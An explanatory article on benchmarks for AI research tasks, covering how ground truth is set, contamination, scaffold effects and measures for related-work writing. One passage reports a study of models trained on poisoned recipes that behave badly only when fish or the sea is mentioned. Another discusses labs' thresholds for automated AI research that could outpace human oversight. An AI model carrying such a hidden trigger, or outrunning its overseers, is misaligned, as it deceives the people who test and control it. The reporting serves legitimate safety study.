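# Benchmarks for AI on research tasks: what tests of ideation, related work, implementation and outcome prediction measure

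## What the tests ask and where their right answers come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In many benchmarks, the system answers questions and a program checks the answers against a key. A newer group takes its tasks from scientific research. These benchmarks test whether language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can propose a study, relate it to earlier studies, carry it out, or predict its outcome. Many of them use AI research, partly because its papers and code are often public and its experiments usually need only a computer.

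Research is hard to grade because a request for a good research idea, for example, has many acceptable answers and no answer key. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide what counts as a right answer, which the field calls the ground truth, and they have done so in different ways.

*AI4Research* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI in research, divides the work into understanding papers, surveying the literature, discovery, writing and peer review, and describes the output of each stage as the input of the next. Benchmarks often test one stage on its own. *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of four research tasks, does this on purpose, because a stand-alone task with a clear input and output makes it easier to see how well a model did at that step.

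### Five kinds of test, made from one invented paper

As an example, the invented paper *Skip What You Know* trains a small language model to sort customer emails by topic. Ordinary training shows the model every email many times, including thousands that it already sorts correctly. The paper's method removes emails after each pass through the data if the model sorts them correctly and with high confidence. The model reaches 84% accuracy on new emails, the same as with ordinary training, in 60% of the time.

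Then they mislabel a fifth of the training emails on purpose and repeat the comparison. Ordinary training now reaches 79% and their method only 70%. The model's prediction seldom matches a wrong label, so the filter keeps the mislabelled emails and discards correctly labelled ones. With each pass, wrong labels make up a larger share of what remains.

An expert-question test gives the system a question that requires specialist knowledge and has a short or multiple-choice answer. An example might be "A filter removes the examples that a model classifies correctly and confidently. A fifth of the labels are wrong. Does the share of wrong labels in the remaining data rise, fall or stay the same?" The correct answer is that it rises. Lou and colleagues built a test of this kind from 1,049 equations in published papers on language processing. They had GPT-4 write three wrong versions of each equation,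 and the tested systems had to judge from the surrounding text whether a given version was correct.

In an ideation test, the system receives a topic or a problem, perhaps with summaries of earlier papers, and proposes a research question, a hypothesis or a method. The designer would hide *Skip What You Know* and describe only the waste it was meant to reduce. The text a system is shown can still reveal what is hidden. For a task on designing experiments, Lou and colleagues gave models the text of 100 papers up to the first experiment. They first had GPT-4 delete any sentence that gave the experiments away, which removed about a tenth of the sentences.

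A related-work test gives the system a title and abstract, and sometimes a pool of candidate papers. The system must then find, cite and organise the earlier literature. A good section for the invented paper would cover research on ordering training examples by difficulty and research on learning from wrong labels, and would explain why the two belong together. Chen and colleagues treat finding the papers and writing the section as separate tasks. This is sensible because a system can retrieve the right papers and still write a poor account of them.

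In an implementation test, the system gets instructions, data and a computer, and has to produce working code and usually results. In a reproduction, it reruns the paper's original code on the original data to check whether the result is 84% again. In a replication, the designer withholds the code, and the system rebuilds the experiment from the paper's description and tests whether the findings hold. In other implementation tests, the system starts from an ordinary training script rather than a paper, and has to make the script faster or the model better within a time limit.

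An outcome-prediction test describes an experiment but leaves out the results, and the system has to predict them without running the experiment. For example, it might have to predict which method is more accurate when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Someone who had seen only the paper's first experiment might well pick the new method, which would be incorrect.

| Test | Output | Usual source of the right answer | Skill claimed |
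|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | A short answer or a choice | A known answer | Knowledge and reasoning in a field |
| Ideation | A question, hypothesis or method | Experts' ratings, or a model applying a list of criteria | Originality, and a sense of what is worth pursuing |
| Related work | A cited account of earlier papers | The published section | Command of the literature |
| Implementation | Working code and results | The result of running it, or a list of criteria | Engineering and experimental skill |
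| Outcome prediction | A predicted number or winner | The result of the real experiment | Foresight about what will work |

### Four sources of ground truth

A system taking the ideation test might propose keeping every email but showing each one less often as the model grows more confident about it. Whether that counts as a good answer depends on who or what judges it.

A reference solution is a known good answer, such as a published paper's text, code or numbers, with which the designers compare the output. The proposal resembles the published method but removes nothing, so it would fail a strict comparison and pass a loose one. Lou and colleagues prefer reference solutions. They complain that most earlier studies took up highly subjective problems that need expert evaluation, which is laborious and hard to reproduce. In their experiment-design task, ten experienced doctoral students listed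 each paper's key experiments and the reasons for them, and other experts challenged the lists until both sides agreed. Scoring could then run automatically, but a sound experiment that nobody had listed would earn little or nothing.

With expert judgement, people who work in the field rate the output or choose the better of two. One researcher might give the proposal seven out of ten for novelty and another four. Those who favour expert judgement think only practitioners can recognise the worth of an untried idea. Si and colleagues used this method in a large 2024 study, in which human researchers assessed ideas written by language models.

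A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, and a model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, here using a rubric. A rubric for the invented paper might award three points for naming a signal that the model has learnt an example, two for saying what happens to mislabelled examples, and one for including ordinary training as a comparison. The proposal gets three out of six. The main argument for this method is that people take a long time to grade open-ended work, while a model can apply a checklist thousands of times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, argues more generally that frequent releases call for evaluations that scale. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, notes that longer answers to the company's medical benchmark, HealthBench, have more chances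 to satisfy the criteria, whether or not they are more useful. OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length.

The remaining source of right answers is measurement, in which someone tries the proposal and records what happens. If the proposal reaches 84% in 70% of the usual time, it works, whatever anybody thought of it beforehand. People who prefer measurement regard opinions and resemblances as only stand-ins for such results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company is retiring a DNA-design test that treated another model's predictions as the truth. As systems improve, OpenAI expects it to become harder to tell real progress in biology from skill at copying the predictor's mistakes, and it wants tests that make more use of laboratory data. But measurement is often expensive, and it covers only what someone thought to measure. In the example above, the score and the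 time don't show whether the proposal taught anyone anything about learning.

Designers also combine these sources. ExploitGym, a computer-security benchmark described in the same system card, counts an attack only if it succeeds on a running target and a model judge then confirms that it used the intended weakness.

### What can make a score misleading

Contamination means that test answers were in a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. For example, a model trained on *Skip What You Know* can "predict" the 70% without reasoning about wrong labels. The usual defence is to test on papers published after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. If the cut-off is in March and the paper appears in June, the paper was not in the training data, though a blog post on the same idea may have been.

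OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's cut-off. Astra still did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory cannot explain all of its lead.

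Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A model that must write the email-sorting code in one attempt can fail because of a single typo. If the scaffold runs the code and returns the error message, the same model may well fix the mistake. Published scores for the same model can therefore describe rather different systems.

Guessing also earns points. In a pairwise comparison, where the task is to pick the better of two items, random guessing is right half the time on average. Over 100 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a score of 55% is weak evidence of skill. Over 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so guessing would rarely produce a score of 55%.

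The chance level depends on the test's format. Lou and colleagues scored their equation test with F1, which combines recall (the share of correct equations that a model accepts) with precision (the share of accepted equations that are correct). They put the chance level at 40%, which is also what a program would score by accepting every equation. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 1/4, because each correct equation comes with three wrong ones, so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The top models in their study reached about 46%, only about six points above chance.

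When judges supply the ground truth, it matters whether they agree. The agreement rate is how often two judges, human or model, make the same choice. If two researchers each pick the better proposal in the same 100 pairs and make the same choice in 70, their agreement rate is 70%. If they had chosen by tossing coins, it would have been about 50%.

The broadest worry is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A model that answered every ideation question by suggesting that the researchers drop some of the training data would do well on *Skip What You Know*, but its score would reflect that habit rather than skill at ideation. Psychologists developed the concept for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They check whether scores on a test correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those. *What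 AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts that method to 56 AI benchmarks.

Benchmark designers do not often check construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts then read. Only 53.4% of these papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that is a generous count, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead was due to chance. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, and a definition of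 "a good research idea" would surely be contested too.

These figures need some care because the review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Two of its reviewers also had trouble agreeing when they coded the same 46 papers. Their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Most benchmarks in the review also had answer keys. About 81% scored at least part of their tasks by exact match, while 17% used model judges and 13% used human ratings. Tests of ideation or replication rely much more on judges, so their results are also subject to the judges' errors.

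### Why AI safety researchers watch these tests

An AI system that can do AI research could help build its successor, which might do the job faster. OpenAI says it fears that new capabilities and risks would then arrive too quickly for its oversight to keep up, endangering human control. Its framework therefore sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI says that at this point it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities,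 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets critical levels for machine-learning research.

These thresholds concern the pace of a whole field or company, but benchmarks measure performance on tasks, so someone has to judge what the results imply about the thresholds. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier version of its threshold had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

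Safety researchers would also like to know whether AI could do some of their work, which needs judgement that is hard to verify. Running a training script shows whether it is faster, but no single run can confirm that a model has no hidden aims, and a mistaken argument for the model's safety may look just like a sound one. OpenAI's self-improvement test suite includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments. These tasks can be marked because OpenAI's researchers had already found every one of the problems.

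## Grading against a known answer: expert questions, recovered ideas and reproduced results

The main attraction of a reference solution is that a program can use it to grade thousands of attempts cheaply and will give the same attempt the same mark each time. The public leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a test of rerunning published research, lists 49 entries, none of which needed a panel of experts to grade it. A reference also keeps graders' tastes from affecting the score. A researcher who is tired of a fashionable method may mark down every proposal that uses it, but that preference doesn't affect the mark when the right answer is a paper's reported result, such as 84%.

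Another advantage of using published research as a reference is that researchers have already tried the ideas and convinced reviewers that they work. If a system reaches the same idea as a published paper, there is already evidence for it, whereas an expert who rates an untried idea has to guess whether it would work.

These arguments are strongest when a question has exactly one right answer, as exam questions are supposed to.

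### Expert questions

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field then tried them, as did skilled people from other fields who had full use of the web. If the specialists agree with the answer key, it is probably correct, and if the outsiders fail, the question probably needs expertise. GPQA Diamond, the subset that AI companies usually quote, contains questions that passed both checks. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, no longer regards GPQA as a strong signal of progress, because leading models match or exceed human experts on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published methods of an independent testing firm, now lists GPQA Diamond under "legacy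 evaluations".

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built a harder replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects, in formats that suit automatic grading. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Some are very narrow. Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, mention one about translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and another about how many pairs of tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports.

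The organisers tested each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Experts then reviewed the rest. Later, Scale AI used models with web search to flag questions whose answers might be online, checked these by hand and removed the easy ones. It also keeps a private set of questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones in training.

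Because the organisers had selected questions that models failed, the first scores were bound to be low. The best model in the 2025 paper scored 8%. By August 2026 the top score in tests by Artificial Analysis was 55.5%, from Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its successor, working with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions with images, which reduces the set to 2,158, and tools such as web search can help a lot with obscure facts. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 8% to 74%.

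The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses it in its current index and has moved the original exam to the legacy list. The new set may not stay difficult for long either. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on it in October 2026.

Grading against an answer key still needs a judge to decide, for example, whether "one half" matches a key that reads "0.5". Artificial Analysis uses a language model for this. The task is much narrower than rating an idea, so mistakes should be rarer.

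Exam questions leave out most of what researchers do. Someone else has chosen the question, knows that it has an answer and has supplied what is needed to find it. Researchers often start without any of this, and may spend a month discovering that a question was badly posed. Exams also don't require collecting data or working out why an experiment gave a strange result. Scale AI itself cautions that a high score on the exam would not, on its own, suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

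OpenAI tried to get closer to real work with OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), a set of 20 problems from its own research and engineering, described in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day. One might concern a training run whose measurements had started to look odd. The model received the code and the run's records and had to explain the cause, which OpenAI's staff had already found. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score, 8.33%. OpenAI cited its self-improvement tests, including OPQA, as grounds for concluding that GPT-5.4 Thinking had not reached the "High" threshold.

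A few months later OpenAI dropped the set because a review had found that some of the problems "were not solvable under test conditions". This could happen if, for example, the model never received a log file containing a necessary clue. OpenAI does not say how many problems were faulty, but if there were five, a perfect system could have scored only 75%.

This kind of error is worrying in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable than it is. It probably did not change the conclusion about GPT-5.4 Thinking, though. Even if half the problems had been impossible, its overall score of 8.33% would mean about 17% on the solvable half, which is still poor.

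OpenAI's newer debugging test uses 41 real bugs that took experienced staff hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, and says this is still below its indicative level for "High".

### Recovering the idea of a hidden paper

A request for a research idea has no known answer to grade against, so several groups have created one by hiding a published paper, describing the problem it addressed and checking whether a model comes up with the same idea. IdeaBench, from 2024, does this for biomedical papers, giving the model background knowledge and asking for a hypothesis. AI Idea Bench 2025 does it for papers on AI, and also judges ideas against wider reference material. Some related-work tests similarly compare the model's section with the published one.

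Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided the task into steps in *ResearchBench*. They assume that most hypotheses combine a research background with a few "inspirations", or pieces of knowledge from elsewhere. For backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, they give the background as the problem of adjusting a model with several layers and the inspiration as the chain rule from calculus. For the invented paper *Skip What You Know*, the background would be the time wasted on emails that the model already sorts correctly, and the inspiration might be the habit of setting aside flashcards once you know them.

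In symbols, a hypothesis h is a function of the background b and the inspirations i₁ to iₖ. Liu and colleagues approximate the chance of reaching it as a product over the inspirations:

P(h | b) ≈ ∏ⱼ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) × P(hⱼ | b, iⱼ, hⱼ₋₁)

Here, I is the literature available to search, and hⱼ is the hypothesis after j inspirations. The first factor is the chance of finding the next useful inspiration, given the background and the hypothesis so far. The second is the chance of correctly combining that inspiration with the background and the hypothesis. Because the factors multiply, a low chance at either step keeps the overall probability low. Liu and colleagues test the two abilities separately, and also test how well models rank the finished hypotheses.

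The benchmark uses 1,386 papers published in 2024 in leading journals across 12 disciplines. A language model extracted each paper's question, inspirations and hypothesis to build the reference answers. Five doctoral students checked 62 of these extractions against the original papers and found no major error in 91.9% and no error in 82.3%.

In the test of retrieving inspirations, the model saw the titles and abstracts of 75 candidates for each paper. Two or three were the real inspirations. The rest were decoys, about 25 each from closely related papers, papers in the same discipline, and papers in unrelated disciplines. The model chose the best three from each group of 15, then the best three of the 15 that remained. GPT-4o, the best model, kept a given real inspiration 45.65% of the time, compared with 4% for random choice.

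Part of this success comes from spotting the topic. In the first round, the models kept over half of the closely related decoys but only about 2% of the unrelated ones. A model that could only recognise the 28 or so papers nearest the topic, and chose three of them at random, would keep a real inspiration about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so four times as often, so it was doing more than matching topics.

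**Composing a hypothesis.** Next, the model received the correct inspirations and had to combine them with the background. A model judge compared the result with the published hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 5. To score 5, a hypothesis had to include all the key points, use them in nearly the same way and add nothing superfluous. Two matching key points earned 3 and one earned 2. Qwen Plus did best, with 57.46% of the available marks, or about 2.9 out of 5.

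**Ranking hypotheses.** Finally, the model compared the published hypothesis with 15 others, one pair at a time. The researchers had models write ten of these using only some of the real inspirations, and the other five using decoys. Many models tended to choose the first hypothesis in a pair, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always chose the first would score 50%. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this, changing its choice in 91.67% of pairs when the order was reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its choice in 19.17% of pairs and ranked 81.59% correctly.

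| Model | Real inspirations kept in the final three | Hypothesis composition | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4% | – | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9% | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.9% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen Plus | 43.4% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | not reported | 81.6% |

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are out of date. Ranking accuracy varied enormously between models, but larger models were hardly better at retrieval than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that finding inspirations depends more on an intuition that models gain from training on millions of papers than on the reasoning skills that later training adds.

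They also conclude that models might already discover hypotheses autonomously, calling them "research hypothesis mines". The results don't support so strong a claim, because the model started from correct materials in each test. Composition began with the real inspirations, and ranking always included the published hypothesis. A model working alone would carry its mistakes from one step to the next. If a hypothesis needs two inspirations and the model independently finds each one 46% of the time, it will find both only about 21% of the time. It would then have to combine them properly and recognise that it had done so.

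### Good ideas that the paper's authors did not have

The rival to *Skip What You Know* that keeps every email but shows the familiar ones less often would score about 3 out of 5 on the ResearchBench scale. It shares two of the paper's key points, using confidence as a signal and updating after each pass, but it doesn't remove emails. It may still be the better idea, since it never throws away correctly labelled emails and so might cope better when other labels are wrong, but its score would be the same whether it worked or failed.

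An informal experiment from 2026 tested whether models could "autocomplete" four recent AI safety papers. The models were given each paper's main finding and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. A model judge then counted how many of the paper's actual follow-ups, which were hidden from the models, they had recovered. A proposal counted only if it changed the same thing and measured it in a comparable way, though it could predict a different outcome. Together, seven models recovered all eight follow-ups from one paper but only two of seven from another.

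The difficult paper was about models that misbehave only in certain contexts. In its experiments, models trained on recipes in which some of the fish dishes were poisonous behaved well on ordinary test questions but badly when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the hidden experiments linked this finding to inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it otherwise. None of the models being evaluated proposed this link.

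They did propose other experiments. One was to poison every recipe except the fish, to see whether the effect depended on fish. Another was to give the finished model to a tester who knew nothing about the training data and see whether they could find the trigger. Both experiments are sensible, but they scored zero.

The marking may not explain all the failures, however. The experimenter later showed three of the models one of the inoculation findings and asked for the rest. They sometimes proposed the most obvious extension, but in 35 runs none proposed either of the two deeper experiments. The models may have missed something that the paper's authors saw, but a count of matches cannot distinguish this from choosing other, equally good experiments.

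The ranking of the models was also odd, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on all four papers when each could make 64 proposals. This could be chance, since each model had only four runs per paper, or the score could partly reflect how closely a model's habits resemble those of the papers' authors. The large allowance also affects the score, because useless proposals aren't penalized. On one paper, GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 2.5 of 12 experiments with four proposals and 8.8 with 64, but a laboratory would have to pay to run all 64.

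One critic of the experiment, who was building a similar test, suggested a partial remedy, which was to ask only for experiments that somebody would *have* to run to support the main claim. Any competent proposal for *Skip What You Know* should include a comparison with ordinary training, but another team might reasonably have skipped the test with mislabelled emails, even though it is a good idea. Asking only for necessary experiments makes it less likely that a good proposal is marked wrong because it differs from the paper. It also excludes the more imaginative experiments, which are arguably the ones most worth testing for. Lou and colleagues' experiment-design task, which uses agreed lists of key experiments, involves a similar compromise.

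### Whether the model remembers the paper

Hidden-paper tests are also exposed to contamination. Liu and colleagues used only papers from 2024 to reduce this risk, but researchers often post preprints long before journal publication, so a 2024 paper may describe an idea that was online in 2023. The original 1,386 papers offer little protection for models trained after those papers appeared. Because extraction is automatic, the researchers can rebuild the benchmark from newer papers, but scores on the new version will not be strictly comparable with the old ones.

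Telling whether a model has memorised a paper is surprisingly hard. The autocomplete experimenter first showed each model the paper with its follow-ups removed and asked whether it recognised the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes for one of the four papers. The critic pointed out that Haiku was released in October 2025, two months before that paper, so the paper could not have been in its training data. Both models' answers were most likely made up.

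The experimenter then gave the models only the titles and asked for the authors' surnames. No model named any author for the paper that Haiku had claimed to know. For the paper on poisonous recipes, three models named four of the five authors. Most of the same people had written a well-known earlier paper on a closely related subject, so a model could have guessed the names without having seen the new paper.

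To check whether a model had memorized a paper, the critic preferred to give it the title and authors and ask for as many details of the findings as possible. Giving the same test to a model that certainly predates the paper shows how many details can be guessed by luck. If a newer model does no better, there is little sign that it memorized the paper. In this case, both sides came to think that memorization had probably not affected the results, although the critic still worried about the small number of papers and runs.

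### Reproduced results

When a system reruns a paper's code, the right answer is a known number, so a different number is wrong. CORE-Bench grades systems this way on published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its easiest level, the agent (a model that can use a computer) only has to interpret results. At the hard level, it receives the paper's code and must install the necessary software, run the code and find the answers in the output and figures.

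For *Skip What You Know*, the agent might discover that the training script fails with the current version of a library. It would find and install the older version, then start the training. Then it would search the output for the accuracy when a fifth of the labels are wrong, and report 70%.

It might also get 70.4%, because training usually involves some randomness. The designers therefore needed a rule for how close is close enough. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. The standard formula for n runs is

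mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the runs and t allows for having estimated it from so few. With three runs, t is 4.30 and the range extends about 5s on either side of the mean. If the runs gave 69.8%, 70.0% and 70.2%, then s is 0.2 points and the accepted range is roughly 69% to 71%. An agent that reported 70.4% would pass, and one that reported 74% would not.

The rule fails when the code has no randomness, because all three runs then give the same answer, s is zero, and the range shrinks to a single point. Another computer may round the last decimal places differently, so an agent could do everything right and still miss that point by a billionth.

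This drew little attention at first, when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks and most failures were genuine. It came to light in late 2025. Researchers at Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, had reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with their standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The score rose to 78%, and Carlini noticed that some of the remaining failures looked like marking errors.

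The team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), describes problems in nine tasks. Some had the rounding fault, and others had instructions with more than one reasonable reading, though the program accepted only one. The team checked the agent's answers to eight of the tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It removed the ninth because the paper's code downloaded data from a web address that no longer worked, so nobody could have reproduced the result. The score rose to 95%, with two genuine failures left, and the team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025.

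The change of scaffold had made a larger difference than the regrading, and it did not help every model:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of these four models with one scaffold and the worst with the other. The team could not explain why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The ranking was misleading even though the answer key was objective, because the team had assumed that one scaffold would be fair to all models.

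It would be unfair to compare the 95% score with another agent's automatic score, because the leaderboard gives a hand-checked score for that run only. Searching for wrongly failed answers can also only raise a score, because answers that the program wrongly accepted still count. Neither point casts much doubt on the conclusion that the agent could do nearly all the tasks.

The tasks are easier than reproducing a typical paper in full, because the designers left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run and asked for particular results instead of everything in the paper. They planned to follow up with a private set of other papers and with reproduction on a much larger scale.

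Grading by reproduction also rewards agreement with a paper even where the paper is wrong, and a bigger sample would not fix this. Suppose a bug in *Skip What You Know* had let some of the test emails into the training data. A faithful rerun would produce the same inflated 84% and get full marks, while an agent that found and corrected the bug would report a lower number and fail. Reproduction is still valuable because many papers fail even this check.

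A published number can also be used to measure partial success. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, does this in ReproBAIT, which tests whether agents can independently reproduce biological AI models from published papers. In results OpenAI published in September 2026, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This method gives credit for getting close, but it is hard to tell from the final number where an attempt went wrong. PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate whole AI papers, therefore breaks each paper into many smaller requirements and has a model judge mark them against a rubric.

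## Related-work writing: comparison with the published section

A published paper's related-work section can also serve as a reference solution. The benchmark designer hides the section from the system and compares what the system writes with the original.

Writing a related-work section means finding the right earlier papers, describing them accurately, grouping them and explaining how the new paper differs from them. For example, *Skip What You Know* removes some training examples, whereas earlier methods that order examples by difficulty keep all of them.

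Comparing the reference lists of the generated and published sections tests only whether the system found the right papers. Checking each sentence against the paper it cites tests accuracy. It is harder to score how well the section groups earlier papers and positions the new one among them. For this, benchmark designers have tried comparing the structure of the two sections, classifying the role of each citation, and using model judges.

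### Word overlap

The first systems for writing related-work sections, from around 2010, copied sentences from the cited papers and arranged them. *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) reports that before large language models, researchers mostly treated the task as a kind of summarisation. Researchers often scored the generated sections as they scored summaries, with ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004 that count the words or phrases two texts share. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text.

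Suppose the published section contains the sentence "Curriculum methods order examples by difficulty but never remove them." A system writes "Curriculum methods order examples by difficulty and often remove them." Each sentence has ten words and they share eight in the same order, so the score is 0.8, although the system's sentence reverses the main point. Another system writes "Earlier work sorts the data from easy to hard and keeps all of it." This is correct, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the original.

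BERTScore, a later measure, uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, so it handles paraphrase better. It still doesn't measure whether the citations are right or the argument makes sense.

### Citation recall and precision

A direct comparison of the reference lists is a better test of finding papers. If R is the set of papers that the authors cited and G is the set that the system cited, then

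recall = |G ∩ R| / |R| and precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where G ∩ R is the set of papers on both lists. Suppose the published section of *Skip What You Know* cites 20 papers, the system cites 15, and 9 are on both lists. Recall is 9/20, or 45%, and precision is 9/15, or 60%.

The system's other six citations all count as errors. Perhaps two are irrelevant, but the other four are good papers about wrong labels that the authors did not know about or left out to save space. An expert would then accept 13 of the 15 citations, or 87%, but precision would still be 60%, the same as if the system had invented all six. Recall has a similar weakness, because authors often cite one of several interchangeable papers, and a system that picks a different one gets no credit.

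A more thorough search can lower precision. If the system adds ten more relevant papers and the authors cited only two of them, recall rises to 55% but precision falls to 44%. The same trade-off appears in tests on literature surveys, which cover a whole topic instead of positioning one paper. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a research system that retrieved about 100 papers for each survey. It found more of the experts' references than competing systems did, but only 26% of its citations were on the experts' lists, compared with 55% for a system with a narrower search. In *TaxoBench* (2026), no agent found much more than a quarter of the papers that experts had cited. Three newer agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

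### RWGBench: choosing, placing, organising and framing citations

*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats related-work writing as a series of decisions about citations. Its test set has 100 papers from 2023 to 2025, all accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML, three leading machine-learning conferences. The systems draw on a collection of 1.09 million papers, which contains about 98% of the references in an average test paper, so gaps in the collection rarely cause low scores.

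In the standard set-up, a search program picks 50 candidate papers from the collection. The model receives their titles and abstracts, and the target paper's title, abstract and introduction. It then writes a section that cites the candidates by number. Xie and colleagues score the model's choice of citations with recall and precision, and apply other measures to how it uses them.

To assess placement, a small language model checks whether each cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. A citation scores 1 if the abstract supports the sentence, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 otherwise. The researchers also measure the number of citations per sentence and the share of papers that a section cites only once, which shows whether the system cites the same few papers repeatedly.

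To compare organisation, they split both sections into blocks and look for blocks with similar content in the same order. This resembles ROUGE-L but compares the meaning of passages instead of exact words.

For framing, a classifier labels the role of each citation as motivation, background, uses, extends, similarities, differences or future work. If the system's section has gₖ citations in role k and the published section has rₖ, the score for that role is

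Fₖ = 2 × min(gₖ, rₖ) / (gₖ + rₖ)

and the framing score is the average over all the roles that appear in either section. Suppose the authors of *Skip What You Know* cite 12 papers as background, 4 to point out differences and 4 because they use their methods. The system cites 14 as background and 1 to point out a difference. The scores for the three roles are 0.92, 0.40 and 0, so the framing score is 0.44. The system has described the field but has barely connected the new paper to it.

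GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, cited 14.0% of the authors' references when the search program matched keywords and 17.5% when it matched meanings. These figures were low largely because the search program found few of the references. Even when it matched meanings, its 50 candidates included only 18.2% of the authors' references on average, and GPT-5.5 cited nearly all of those. However, GPT-5.5 seems to have done little selecting. Its precision, the share of its citations that were among the authors' references, was 10.4%, compared with about 9% for a system that cited every candidate.

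To separate finding papers from writing about them, Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the authors' own references as its candidates:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 with search by meaning | GPT-5.5 with the authors' references | Published section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 17.5% | 97.1% | 100% by definition |
| Citation precision | 10.4% | 100% | 100% by definition |
| Support for the citing sentence | 0.528 | 0.554 | 0.866 |
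| Citations per sentence | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Organisation | 0.605 | 0.609 | 1 by definition |
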